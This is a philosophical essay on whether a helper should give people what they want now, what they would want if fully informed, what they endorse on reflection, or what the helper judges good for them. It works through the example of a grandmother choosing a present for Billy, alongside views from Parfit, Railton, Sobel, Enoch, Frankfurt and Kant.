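# Helping people get what they would want on reflection, or promoting one's own view of value

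## What it can mean to help someone

To help someone is to act for that person's sake. Philosophers have long debated how much help people owe each other. A separate question is what a helper should aim at once she has decided to help. For example, Billy wants an Xbox as a present, but his grandmother wants him to have a guide to wildflowers. She can afford either, is fond of him, and gains nothing from the choice herself. If she means to buy the present for Billy's sake, which should she buy?

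She could go by what Billy wants today, what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer, what he approves of when he reflects, or what she believes is good for him. A doctor, a charity or a government faces the same choice with more at stake. Often all four standards lead to the same action, so the choice between them is difficult only when they lead to different ones.

### Four standards for one present

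Billy's *actual preference* is what he wants now, with whatever knowledge and confusions he has. He wants the Xbox. His grandmother, the *helper*, can learn this by asking Billy, the *recipient*. But people sometimes want things by mistake. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, describes someone who wants to go cycling and doesn't know it will rain. Once he is out in the rain, he will strongly want not to be there. Billy may be in a similar position if the game he has in mind doesn't run on the Xbox.

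An *idealised preference* is what a person would want after a specified improvement in their knowledge, reasoning or reflection, called the *idealisation procedure*. People often do something like this for themselves. Heathwood, choosing a flight, collected the prices, departure times and layovers, kept them all in mind, and then saw which flight he preferred. Some philosophers go much further and use *full information*, a procedure that gives a person all the relevant facts, including what each option would be like to live through. A fully informed Billy might still want the Xbox, or he might want the guide now that he knows what a walk is like for someone who can name the plants. He might also want something else instead, such as a dog.

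*Reflective endorsement* is a person's own approval of a desire, or of help they received, when they step back and consider it. This approval comes from the person as they are, not from an improved version of them, and what they endorse can differ from what they want. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, imagines an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful to take. The user wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, and supplies never run out. He gets what he wants every day of his life, but he always regrets having become an addict.

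But approval after the event is an unreliable test. Billy might be glad of whichever present he got, the Xbox or the guide. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a man can spend the evening at a party or at home with *King Lear* and would regret neither choice. If the absence of regret showed that an evening was the better one, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit instead proposes comparing how strongly the man would prefer each evening if he had chosen it. For Billy, the comparison is between how glad he would be of each present if he got it.

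The grandmother may instead act on her own view, such as a belief that a child who learns to notice plants has a richer life. By the usual definition, acting on that belief makes her an altruist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* reserves the word for behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit another person for that person's sake. The recipient need not see things the same way. A child may think of his tennis lessons as just fun, while his instructor gives them because she thinks they are good for him. A woman may study philosophy because the problems are deep, and find it strange to hear that her studies are part of her own good. Her friends could still believe it and be right. But the helper has no special authority on what is good for the recipient either, so the grandmother may have an admirable motive and still do Billy no good.

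Someone can appear to be helping a person while only promoting something they value themselves. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a reader so devoted to Joyce's *Ulysses* that he wants the novel to have readers who love and understand it, and doesn't care whether those readers are any better off. Similarly, if the grandmother just wants wildflowers to have admirers, Billy is a means of promoting something she values. She may look the same from the outside as a grandmother who wants to help Billy, but the two would act differently if they learned that the guide was harming him.

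### What a person wants and what is good for that person

What Billy wants and what is good for Billy are different things, though so far they have looked roughly the same. The difference is clearest in cases where people care about somebody else.

Suppose a man wants his faraway sister not to suffer, even if he will never hear how she is. If she suffers, something he very much did not want has happened, but it is much less clear that his own life has gone worse. A stranger who relieves her pain does what the brother wanted, but on the ordinary understanding, the stranger has helped the sister rather than him.

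*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Parfit uses an example to distinguish this from everything the person wants. He meets a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. If fulfilling any desire benefited the person who has it, the recovery would have made Parfit's own life go better. He rejects the theory for that reason.

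One natural response is to count only desires about one's own life. Parfit calls this the Success Theory, and it is harder to apply than it sounds. He imagines himself as an exile who can get no news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory says this is terrible for the child but not bad for the father, who only wanted the child's life to go well. If the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't. He knows equally little in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because the second desire counts as being about his own life, and people could reasonably draw that line elsewhere. Heathwood thinks we shouldn't draw it at all. If someone badly wants their team to win tonight and it does, he finds it hard to see how any theory could deny that the evening went well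 for them in that respect.

An older argument has convinced many philosophers that wants and welfare must sometimes differ. Mark Overvold, whose 1980 paper Heathwood discusses at length, imagined a father who wants more than anything that his four sons attend an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he decides to die for the payout, and his sons go to college and flourish. Heathwood adds that the father knew exactly how both possible futures would go and kept the facts vividly in mind, so his actual preference is also his idealised one. If the best life for a person is whichever life he would prefer with full information, then the father did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. On this view, nobody who acts freely and knowingly could ever sacrifice anything, because such a person always does what he most prefers.

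Heathwood answers that a preference theory of welfare can survive this objection if one adds up the desires the father would have within each life, satisfied and frustrated, weighted by their strength, rather than asking him which whole life he prefers. The long life contains some lasting disappointment about college, but also decades of satisfied desires. It can therefore be much better for him than the short one, even though he prefers the short one. This reply works as a defence of the theory, but even on Heathwood's account, what the father wants when he understands his situation conflicts with what is good for him. Someone who cares about him still has to choose between helping with his plan and talking him out of it.

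A more radical doubt is whether "good for" means anything beyond "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces this doubt to G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that when a person calls pleasure good *for him*, he can mean only that the pleasure is good or that his getting it is good. If Moore was right, the grandmother who benefits Billy is doing the same thing as the grandmother who adds something valuable to the world that happens to be in Billy's life. The entry replies that Moore assumed what he had to prove, that one notion of goodness is enough for every evaluation people want to make. That reply seems fair, because the grandmother who wants admirers for wildflowers and the one who wants a better life for Billy have different aims, which "good" alone can't distinguish.

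### Theories of welfare

If the grandmother decides to aim at Billy's welfare, she needs some account of what it consists in. Philosophers usually sort the candidates into three families, a division that goes back to Parfit:

- Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it.
- Preference-satisfaction theorists, whom most of the literature calls desire theorists, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want after some idealisation.
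- Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

The division is a convenience. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it "now-standard" but argues for a more expansive one. Some views also straddle the division. On one hybrid view, knowledge of plants would be good for Billy, but only if he came to enjoy or want it. Some philosophers also think that children need a theory of their own. A person could think, for example, that Billy's preferences should count for little when he is eight and for almost everything when he is thirty.

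PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports a 2020 survey of philosophers, 967 of whom answered a question on welfare. Of these, 53 per cent accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 19 per cent preference satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism, while 25 per cent gave some other answer. (Respondents could choose more than one.) A helper who treats "give people what they want" as the obvious neutral account of their welfare is therefore taking a position that only a minority of these philosophers favoured, though the survey doesn't settle which account is right.

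The three families may still agree that the Xbox is the best present for Billy. It may be what he would most enjoy and what he most wants, and playing with it may also bring him friends. They would then disagree about why it is good for him. Parfit's example is deception, which most people don't want to suffer. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for a person because that person doesn't want it. An objective list theorist says instead that people don't want to be deceived because deception is bad for them. A helper can ignore this difference in ordinary cases, but not when the recipient's preferences are very unusual. If he doesn't mind being deceived, the Success Theory implies that the deception doesn't harm him, while the objective list theorist would say that it does and that he is wrong not to mind.

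### Whether value depends on anyone's attitudes

We can also ask whether value in general depends on what people want. *Subjectivism* is the view that a person's attitudes, actual or idealised, make things valuable for or relative to that person. *Realism* is the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are, even after reflection. Both belong to metaethics, the study of what value is and how anyone could know about it, and neither implies a particular theory of welfare. A realist can be a hedonist, or can think that satisfying people's preferences is good no matter what anyone thinks of it. A subjectivist can devote herself to giving people pleasure because that is what she cares about.

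The choice does change what it means to say that a helper is imposing her will. Suppose first that realism is true, and knowledge of the living world is good for Billy whether he cares for it or not. Then Billy is missing something when he asks for the Xbox, and if the grandmother knows this, her choice rests on more than her own taste. Whether she may overrule him is a separate question about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being points out that a person could accept a highly élitist theory of welfare and still forbid all paternalistic interference.

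She would also have to be right about the fact, and it is not obvious how she could tell. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, raises a version of this worry for realists generally. Evolution has greatly shaped what people value, and realists must explain how that influence relates to the "independent evaluative truths" they believe in. Many philosophers think they can give such an explanation or do without one. In the PhilPeople survey, 62 per cent of 1,719 respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. The survey question was about morality, which is narrower than value, and anti-realism includes more than subjectivism, so the figures are only a rough guide to the present dispute.

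If subjectivism is true, the grandmother can still tell Billy that he is making a mistake, but only by his own standards. "You would want the guide if you knew what it was like" is a claim about Billy's attitudes, and it may be correct. But suppose Billy would go on wanting the Xbox after every improvement in knowledge and reasoning that she could name. Then each option is valuable relative to the person who prefers it, and no further fact ranks one above the other, so if Billy gets the guide, it is because his grandmother has the money.

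She can't avoid this problem by saying that she is only looking after Billy's welfare. A subjectivist can list the things Billy cares about, such as his own comfort and his friends' happiness, but subjectivism itself doesn't distinguish the things that are good for him from those he merely wants. If she promotes the first group and neglects the second, she is using her own attitudes to divide them, and Billy might divide them differently or not at all.

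Anyone who tries to help others therefore faces a dilemma, which is sharpest for subjectivists. If the helper aims to satisfy all the preferences the recipient would have on reflection, she will sometimes have to work toward ends that are pointless or cruel. But any other standard will sometimes lead her to impose her own will on people who would still want something else after reflection.

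## Helping people get what they would want if they were fully informed

Philosophers who ground value in people's desires often turn from the desires people have to the ones they would have if they knew the facts. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, explains why with a case adapted from Bernard Williams. A woman reaches for a glass that she reasonably believes holds gin and tonic, but it holds petrol and tonic. A friend who knocks it out of her hand goes against what she wants at that moment. Yet she is unlikely to accuse him of imposing his will on her, because she had no wish to drink petrol.

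A helper can aim only to give people what they would want if they were fully informed, and otherwise keep her own opinions out of it. Suppose Billy asks his grandmother for an Xbox so he can play a particular game, but the game doesn't run on the Xbox. She can buy him a different console that runs it and still be serving his ends rather than her own.

### From competent judges to informed preferences

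John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people who know two pleasures should judge which is better. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the modern theories back to this test of "competent judges". Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with pleasure. Mill, as Sobel reads him, replaced that fixed answer with a procedure. Under this procedure, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for her, whatever else is true of the two.

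Mill's judges are other people, so a man who can't stand opera may doubt that their verdict applies to him. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered a version based on the man's own desires. On this version, what is good for him is what he would desire if he had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because someone thinking of moving to a remote island may know the ferry timetable and the average rainfall but not how February there will feel. Sidgwick did not accept this definition in the end, because he thought that calling something good implies a demand of reason, which no forecast of a person's desires could supply.

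Later writers disagreed about how much to improve the person's knowledge and thinking. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. A person's good is the plan she would choose after careful deliberation, knowing the relevant facts and the likely consequences. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), required more than knowledge, because people can know that cigarettes kill and still want one just as much. His procedure, "cognitive psychotherapy", brings the relevant information to mind vividly and repeatedly, and keeps whichever desires survive. Other versions are less demanding. Sobel points out that David Lewis, writing in 1989, required only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every truth, and that Williams required only freedom from false beliefs.

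The economist John Harsanyi came closest to the helper's problem when he asked which preferences a society should try to satisfy. He thought the preferences people show in their behaviour were a poor guide, since ignorance and carelessness shape them. He proposed using a person's "true" preferences instead, meaning those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also excluded sadistic preferences, but that exclusion needs a separate defence. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), focused more on the objects of desire, counting only the desires a person forms by appreciating what those objects are like.

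Most of these writers were offering theories of welfare, so they had to separate desires about a person's own life from the person's other desires. A helper who adopts the standard in its broad form doesn't have to do this, because she aims at everything the informed person would want, including what he would want for his sister or for strangers.

But Billy's grandmother can't define "informed" any way she likes. If a fully informed Billy has to know that wildflowers are worth knowing about, she has built her own opinion into the procedure. Sobel therefore requires a *procedural* idealisation, one that doesn't rule out in advance anything a person might turn out to want. He notes that this isn't enough, because "whatever she wants on Tuesdays while wearing a hat" is procedural in the same sense. The procedure must also reveal what the person really cares about, and it is much harder to say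 what that requires.

### The informed advisor

Most later discussion takes Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), as its model. It is easiest to follow through an example from his *Moral Realism*, published the same year. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk. In fact he is dehydrated, milk will be hard for him to digest, and clear liquids would soon make him feel better.

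To find out what is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus. He is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, temperament and present circumstances, including how he would feel after the milk and after the water, and he makes no mistakes in reasoning about means and ends. The question is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's theory, that is what it is for clear liquids to be good for Lonnie.

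Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself often gives the wrong answer about what is good for Lonnie, because the added information changes what a person needs. It would be good for Lonnie to see a doctor, because he doesn't know what is wrong with him, but Lonnie-Plus already knows the diagnosis and doesn't need to. A similar problem arises with tastes. A woman might want only a few rare bottles if she had drunk every wine in the world, but a friend who gave her one now would waste his money, because she can't tell it from supermarket wine. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it by making the answer depend on what would be true under some condition, when bringing about that condition changes the answer. Railton avoids it by making the informed person an advisor, who knows everything but makes recommendations for someone who doesn't.

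The advisor is still Lonnie in most respects because Railton thought that what is good for a person must be something that person would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Railton calls the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". A panel of doctors might also recommend clear liquids, but their recommendation would not show that the drink suited Lonnie by his own standards.

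Railton's question concerns what the advisor would want Lonnie to *want*, and wanting a thing can have effects of its own. Suppose an eccentric will pay Lonnie a fortune for craving milk at midnight, whether or not he drinks any. Lonnie-Plus would want him to have the craving but would still hope that nobody brought him milk. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen deals with puzzles of this kind by separating approval of someone's having an attitude from approval of their acting on it successfully. A helper should use the second kind of approval as a guide, and ask what the advisor would want to happen.

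The advisor also shares the person's aims, which may not be selfish. The father who dies so that his insurance can send his sons to college already knew all the facts, so his advisor would tell him to go ahead. Someone might try to prevent this by stipulating that the advisor cares only about the father's own good. But then we would need to know what his own good is to describe the advisor, who was meant to tell us. The broad standard avoids this circularity by accepting the advisor's original answer, so the helper should assist the father with his plan, even though he'd be better off without it.

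### The golden rule

The moral case for this standard starts from how people want others to treat them. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, bases the case on the writer's own wishes. He ultimately wants his preferences satisfied, which is not always the same as being happier, so he concludes that the nicest way to treat other people is to satisfy theirs. He calls preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, "basically the Golden Rule". He also thinks it respects people's autonomy more than a morality of maximising happiness, under which one can imagine dragging people off to be happy against their will.

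Suppose a friend can either give a man a place on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day builds a Utopia, which the man will never see. The man understands both options and asks for the second.

Let *C* be how strongly he prefers the cruise to getting nothing, and *U* how strongly he prefers a future with Utopia to one without. If the 5% means five percentage points, and he weighs a prospect by multiplying its value by its chance, the second gift is worth 0.05 × *U* to him. He prefers it whenever *U* is more than twenty times *C*. Many people would care at least that much more about the long-run fate of humanity than about a holiday. But a friend who looks only at the man's own experiences buys him the cruise ticket for his sake, because the cruise adds something to those experiences and a Utopia after his death adds nothing. He is furious with her choice.

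In the second case, Sally wants pleasure for herself, while Bob cares a little about his own pleasure but mostly about Sally's. A helper can give them five units of pleasure each, or nine to Sally and none to Bob. In the table, Bob's concern is assumed to be 80 per cent for Sally's pleasure and 20 per cent for his own.

| | Five units each | Nine for Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's pleasure | 5 | 9 |
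| Bob's pleasure | 5 | 0 |
| Total pleasure | 10 | 9 |
| Value by Sally's standards | 5 | 9 |
| Value by Bob's standards | 5 | 7.2 |

(Bob's last figure is 0.8 × 9. He would prefer the second option at any weight on Sally's pleasure above five ninths, or about 56 per cent. The pleasures listed are final totals, so Bob gets no extra enjoyment from Sally's good fortune.)

A hedonist helper chooses ten units of pleasure over nine and gives Sally and Bob five each. Both of them wanted the other option, and we can suppose that they would still want it if they were fully informed. They could have had it without anyone losing out. Only the helper prefers this outcome, and she meant to act for their sake, not her own.

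These cases also count against views other than hedonism. Any helper who aims at welfare, but thinks welfare leaves out some of what people want on reflection, will sometimes do what nobody she is helping would have chosen. She can reply, correctly in the ordinary sense of "benefit", that she was trying to benefit the man and not his causes. But he could fairly ask why she was so set on benefiting him in that sense when he had told her what he cared about more.

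The helper's task in the cruise case is easy because the man told her what he wanted and understood what he was asking for. Real presents are less clear-cut. A person who receives a donation certificate for her birthday might have wanted a scarf, even if she had been fully informed and had thought it over carefully.

In *The golden rule*, Christiano (2014) applies the same principle to people who don't exist yet. He traces several of his moral intuitions to it, including the priority he gives future generations and the importance he places on bringing people into existence. Someone who is glad to have been born can think that others would also prefer to exist, and give their preference the weight he would want given to his own. He also acknowledges that it is unclear what a person who never exists could prefer, or whether a helper could fail them.

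The golden rule supports the standard only for people who already want their own preferences, rather than their happiness, to guide those who help them. Read literally, it means Billy's grandmother should give him the wildflower guide, because that is what she would like to get. Its defenders mean something more general, that she should be guided by his wants because she wants other people to be guided by hers. But a hedonist who wants his friends to make him as happy as they can, whatever he asks for, would follow the rule by doing the same to them. Many people do want their preferences to guide those who help them, and also want their mistakes corrected, which is why the argument favours informed preferences over actual ones.

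The rule also has no special value for deciding when to help, which Tapper's *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?* counts among the rule's four faults. That objection is limited here, since the helper has already decided to act and only wants to know how.

### Why improve a preference at all?

If people's attitudes make things valuable, it is not obvious why anyone should improve those attitudes first. David Enoch raised this problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005) for everyone who grounds value of any kind in idealised responses. A realist can easily explain why informed desires deserve more attention than ignorant ones, but Enoch argued that a subjectivist can't. Sobel summarises Enoch's argument at length before answering it.

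He compared a desire to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But suppose the watch's reading *determined* the time. If the hands stopped at ten past four, it would be ten past four, and a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, it makes sense to correct Lonnie's desires with more information if there is already a fact about what is good for him that better desires would be more likely to match. If his desires settle what is good for him, it is hard to see what was wrong with the ones he had.

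Enoch considered how a subjectivist could justify relying on informed desires rather than actual ones. She can't say that informed desires track value more reliably, because that would imply that value exists independently of desires. She might say instead that her theory gives the right verdicts in particular cases, whereas a theory based on actual desires would imply that people who want to drink petrol because they don't know what it is should drink it. Enoch granted this for the sake of argument but replied that a theory needs further support, since any number of theories could give the same verdicts. He objected that adding "fully informed" only to avoid bad verdicts is ad hoc.

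Lewis had suggested a better reply, which starts from how people behave. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the resulting desire more than the one we had before. The subjectivist could say that she is only describing this practice. But Enoch thought the practice rests on a belief in independent value. People try to imagine things fully because they believe, perhaps falsely, that this helps them see what is really worth having.

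A subjectivist can accept this last point. She can say that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused, and that she is proposing a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible without the confused belief. Enoch conceded that his argument makes no trouble for a revisionary theory of this kind, though he didn't say that such a theory would succeed. The concession is large because, as Sobel observes, Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the argument doesn't refute some of its most prominent targets. Their defense does commit them to saying that the rest of us are confused about what we mean by "good".

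### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel thinks that a subjectivist can do better than this, and that the reason for idealising was always obvious. On his view, a desire based on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. The woman at the party wants the drink she imagines, and handing her the petrol would not give her that. Information makes her desires respond to the options as they are, and someone who thinks that desires create value has good reason to care what those desires are for.

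He illustrates this with a test to find someone's favourite ice cream. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case traces of toothpaste spoiled the first. These are all idealisations, yet the tester doesn't need to know which flavour ought to win, and could run the test double-blind. The tester is aiming at a fact about what each flavour is like to eat, and nothing about that fact is evaluative until somebody likes or dislikes the flavour. So an improvement can have something to aim at without aiming at an independent truth about value, contrary to what Enoch suggested with his example of the watch.

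Sobel also doubts that anyone chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics have long complained that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, which makes the procedure a poor way to secure a particular answer. This is a fair point about motives, but philosophers could have an innocent motive for choosing full information and still lack a good reason to choose it.

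The dispute is about where a subjectivist starts. Enoch held that she starts from actual desires, because the whole attraction of her view is that it connects a person's good to that person and not to some improved stranger. He accepted that if subjectivism were instead neutral between actual and idealised desires at the outset, giving the right verdicts about cases would be reason enough to idealise. Sobel argues that Enoch is wrong about the starting point. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is not offering a child an alien good, and visitors who ask locals where to eat don't feel threatened by the preferences the advice will give them. People also disown some of their actual desires, as an addict may disown his desire for the next injection. If the aim is to avoid alienating a person from his own good, it makes little sense to defer to every desire he happens to have.

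Enoch did not accept the reply. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he objected again that these philosophers want our responses to constitute the facts about value, but almost always let only a privileged few do so. He had earlier raised the same challenge against Donald Hubin, who relies only on people's existing intrinsic desires (the things they want for their own sake), by asking why some of a person's desires should count and not others.

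Sobel's answer seems good as far as it goes, but the ice-cream test is an easy case for it. The taster already wanted an enjoyable flavour, so she learns only which one she will enjoy. The petrol case works in the same way. Neither case requires anyone to want something new for its own sake, and Hubin could explain both without idealising at all. Cases in which information changes a person's ultimate aims are harder. Suppose a patient wants an operation on her knee, watches an accurate film of the surgery, and is so revolted that she no longer wants it. Her new desire responds to what the operation is really like, but it is hard to believe that it has more authority than the old one. Sobel could say that a complete forecast would also show her, just as vividly, the years of walking without pain. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the case for idealising depend on the forecast being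 complete, and Sobel accepts that an idealisation which can't guarantee a perfect forecast loses this rationale (whether anyone could have one is a further question).

Sobel's rationale also supports only part of the theories it defends. It supports giving people accurate information about their options, but it doesn't obviously support Harsanyi's requirement that they reason with the greatest care, or Brandt's repetition. Kauppinen adds that it can't extend to theories of moral or aesthetic value, which idealise for other purposes. The man who prefers Utopia to a cruise needs an accurate idea of what Utopia would be. He has no use for a forecast of what it would be like *for him*, because he isn't choosing an experience. His case fits Sobel's general principle, that a desire should respond to the real nature of its object, better than it fits the ice cream example.

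Kauppinen offers subjectivists a different reason to idealise, which he finds in David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their first impulses get into trouble that they themselves want to avoid, such as ill health and broken marriages. So they learn to give more weight to desires they form after gathering information and thinking ahead. This reason doesn't depend on any independent truth about value, because the trouble is bad by their own standards. It also suggests a more modest standard than full information, since people need only enough reflection to reliably avoid such trouble. Dorsey, who also defends subjectivism, agrees that it requires some idealisation but thinks that most subjectivists have chosen the wrong kind.

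Enoch has shown that a subjectivist needs a reason for preferring informed desires, and that "the answers are better" is a suspicious one for her to give, but he hasn't shown that she has none. Sobel has a good reason for correcting people's false beliefs about their options, and a less certain one for letting information change their deepest aims. He claims to have shown only that someone who believes informed desires make things valuable can idealise without contradicting herself, not that this belief is true.

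A helper can use the full-information standard whether realism or subjectivism is true, but she should use it differently in each case. If realism is true, the advice of Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, is good evidence about what would help Lonnie, but a helper with strong enough contrary evidence may think the advice is wrong. If subjectivism is true, what Lonnie-Plus would advise determines what would help Lonnie, so the helper can be mistaken only about what that advice would be.

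## Helping people on terms they endorse themselves

Suppose Lonnie asks for milk, but a friend brings him water and explains that Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of him, would have wanted water. Lonnie can fairly complain that Lonnie-Plus doesn't exist and that nobody asked him. A helper who takes this complaint seriously looks for approval from Lonnie himself. She can tell him that he is dehydrated, and argue with him if he still wants the milk, but she helps him only in ways he approves of after thinking it over.

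This is different from giving people whatever they want now. Lonnie may still crave milk after hearing the diagnosis and be glad his friend didn't bring any. So the position needs an account of how a person can endorse one of his desires and disown another. Much of the work on this question comes from philosophers trying to understand free will.

### Approving of one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A *second-order* desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to move him to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug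 so that he can understand his patients, but not want to act on it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour.

Frankfurt compared several addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. A *wanton* has no second-order volitions, so he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Giving the unwilling addict a dose gives him something he wants but still works against him, whereas flushing the drug away serves the desire he identifies with. A helper has no such guidance with the wanton, who doesn't identify with any of his desires. The willing addict endorses his craving, so a helper who relies on endorsement alone has no reason to withhold his drug.

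It is not obvious why a second-order desire should speak for the whole person. Frankfurt accepted that people can form second-order volitions carelessly. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objected that "higher-order desires are simply further desires", with no special authority unless the person identifies with those as well. Suppose a woman on a diet wants cake and wants not to act on that desire, but is also sick of being someone who polices her appetite. She has a third-order desire that opposes her second-order one, and counting levels doesn't settle which is really hers. She could also be as indifferent between her second-order desires as the wanton is between his cravings. Frankfurt later replied that a person can reasonably stop once she has committed herself and has no wish to reconsider, like someone who has checked a sum and sees no point in checking it again. But people also stop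 because they are tired, or because someone has taught them not to question their desires.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, had already proposed looking at what a person values instead. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no good at all in the injury, so there is nothing for other considerations to outweigh. Similarly, a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil loses nothing, by his own standards, when he goes without sex, whereas a man who has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him does lose something, though he thinks the loss worthwhile.

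Watson grants that even an unwelcome desire can give a person a reason to act, since frustration is unpleasant. But that is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower may do this as well as satisfying it would. A helper can therefore either satisfy a desire or help remove it, and she needs to know what the person values to tell which he would count as help. This account explains why the squash player's friends should take away his racquet, but it isn't complete, because someone can wholeheartedly spend Sunday on the sofa without judging that this is the best use of the day.

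A similar problem arises for beliefs. A mother may want to believe that her son is innocent, but wanting the belief doesn't make it any more her own. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) considers two ways of extending Frankfurt's account to beliefs, finds neither very plausible, and defends an alternative in which a higher-order belief has a crucial role.

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tried to explain the authority of reflection without adding another layer of desire. A person who notices an impulse can ask whether it gives her a reason to act. The impulse passes the test of reflective endorsement if she can act on it from a principle she accepts as her own. Such principles come from what Korsgaard called practical identities, the descriptions under which a person values herself, such as being someone's mother. A teacher who feels like giving a tedious pupil a low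 mark can't endorse doing so and still be the kind of teacher she values being. Her reflection ends when she settles on a principle, so she doesn't need a third-order desire to confirm a second-order one.

Korsgaard also thought that anyone who reflected far enough would have to value humanity in every person, and so accept morality. G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed in the same book, imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and whose reflection supports it. Korsgaard answered that the code does bind him in a way, but that he would give it up if he reflected fully. A helper who goes by the Mafioso's present approval can't dismiss the code as something he doesn't really endorse. If she counts only the approval he would give after full reflection, Korsgaard's test becomes another idealisation procedure, which can overrule what he endorses now.

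### Taking up another person's ends

"Beneficence" ordinarily suggests "acts of mercy, kindness, and charity", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*. A benefactor can do all of these without asking the recipient anything. Immanuel Kant's duty of beneficence requires more attention to the recipient. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that treating people as ends in themselves includes trying to further the ends they have set themselves. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he described a duty to make other people's ends one's own, as long as those ends are not immoral.

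Kant thought a benefactor must go by the recipient's idea of happiness rather than her own, and that she can't benefit someone by forcing a gift on him. He made an exception for young children and the insane, so he might have let Billy's grandmother choose the wildflower guide for an eight-year-old. If Billy were thirty, she could still refuse to buy him an Xbox, because Kant allowed people to withhold things they didn't think would make the recipient happy. But she couldn't force the guide on him and call it a benefit just because she thinks it's good.

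But Kant didn't think the recipient's agreement was always enough. He described a landowner who takes away a serf's freedom to seek happiness in his own way, then looks after him kindly. Kant suggested that this care would not really be beneficence, even if the serf had accepted his position because he counted on being treated well. The serf's approval was real, but Kant set it aside because he thought nobody should give up that much freedom. His limits on which ends a helper may share, and on what a recipient may agree to, therefore come from his moral theory and not from the people being helped.

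Herman, in *Challenges of Beneficence*, draws on Kant to argue that helpers should engage with a person's ends rather than simply meet needs, and she divides the duty to assist into three distinct duties. This matters because a stranger can often see what someone needs but not what he is trying to do. If a man hasn't eaten all day, for example, he may be fasting.

Kyla Ebels-Duggan makes a similar argument about love in *Against Beneficence* (2008). She criticises what she calls the benefactor view, that love is essentially a desire for the loved one's welfare for their own sake. Her main example of a proponent is Frankfurt. She instead defends the shared-ends view, that someone who loves another person adopts the ends that person has chosen, and trusts the judgement behind the choice enough to treat those ends as worth pursuing.

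Suppose a man decides to stand for the town council, and his wife expects him to lose and be miserable all winter. If loving him means promoting his welfare, and she is right, she should do what she can to keep him off the ballot. On the view that love means sharing his ends, she should deliver leaflets for him. She can still tell him what she thinks of his chances, because people who share an end often argue about it. But even if he badly wants to win, she can't help him by secretly stuffing the ballot box, because his aim is for people to elect him.

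This view explains why a wife is wrong to manage her husband's life for his own good, since he is as able as she is to decide how to live. It is less convincing as an account of all love. People love parents and spouses whose political or religious aims they would never adopt, and a wife who thought her husband's party was dangerous could love him without helping to hand out its leaflets.

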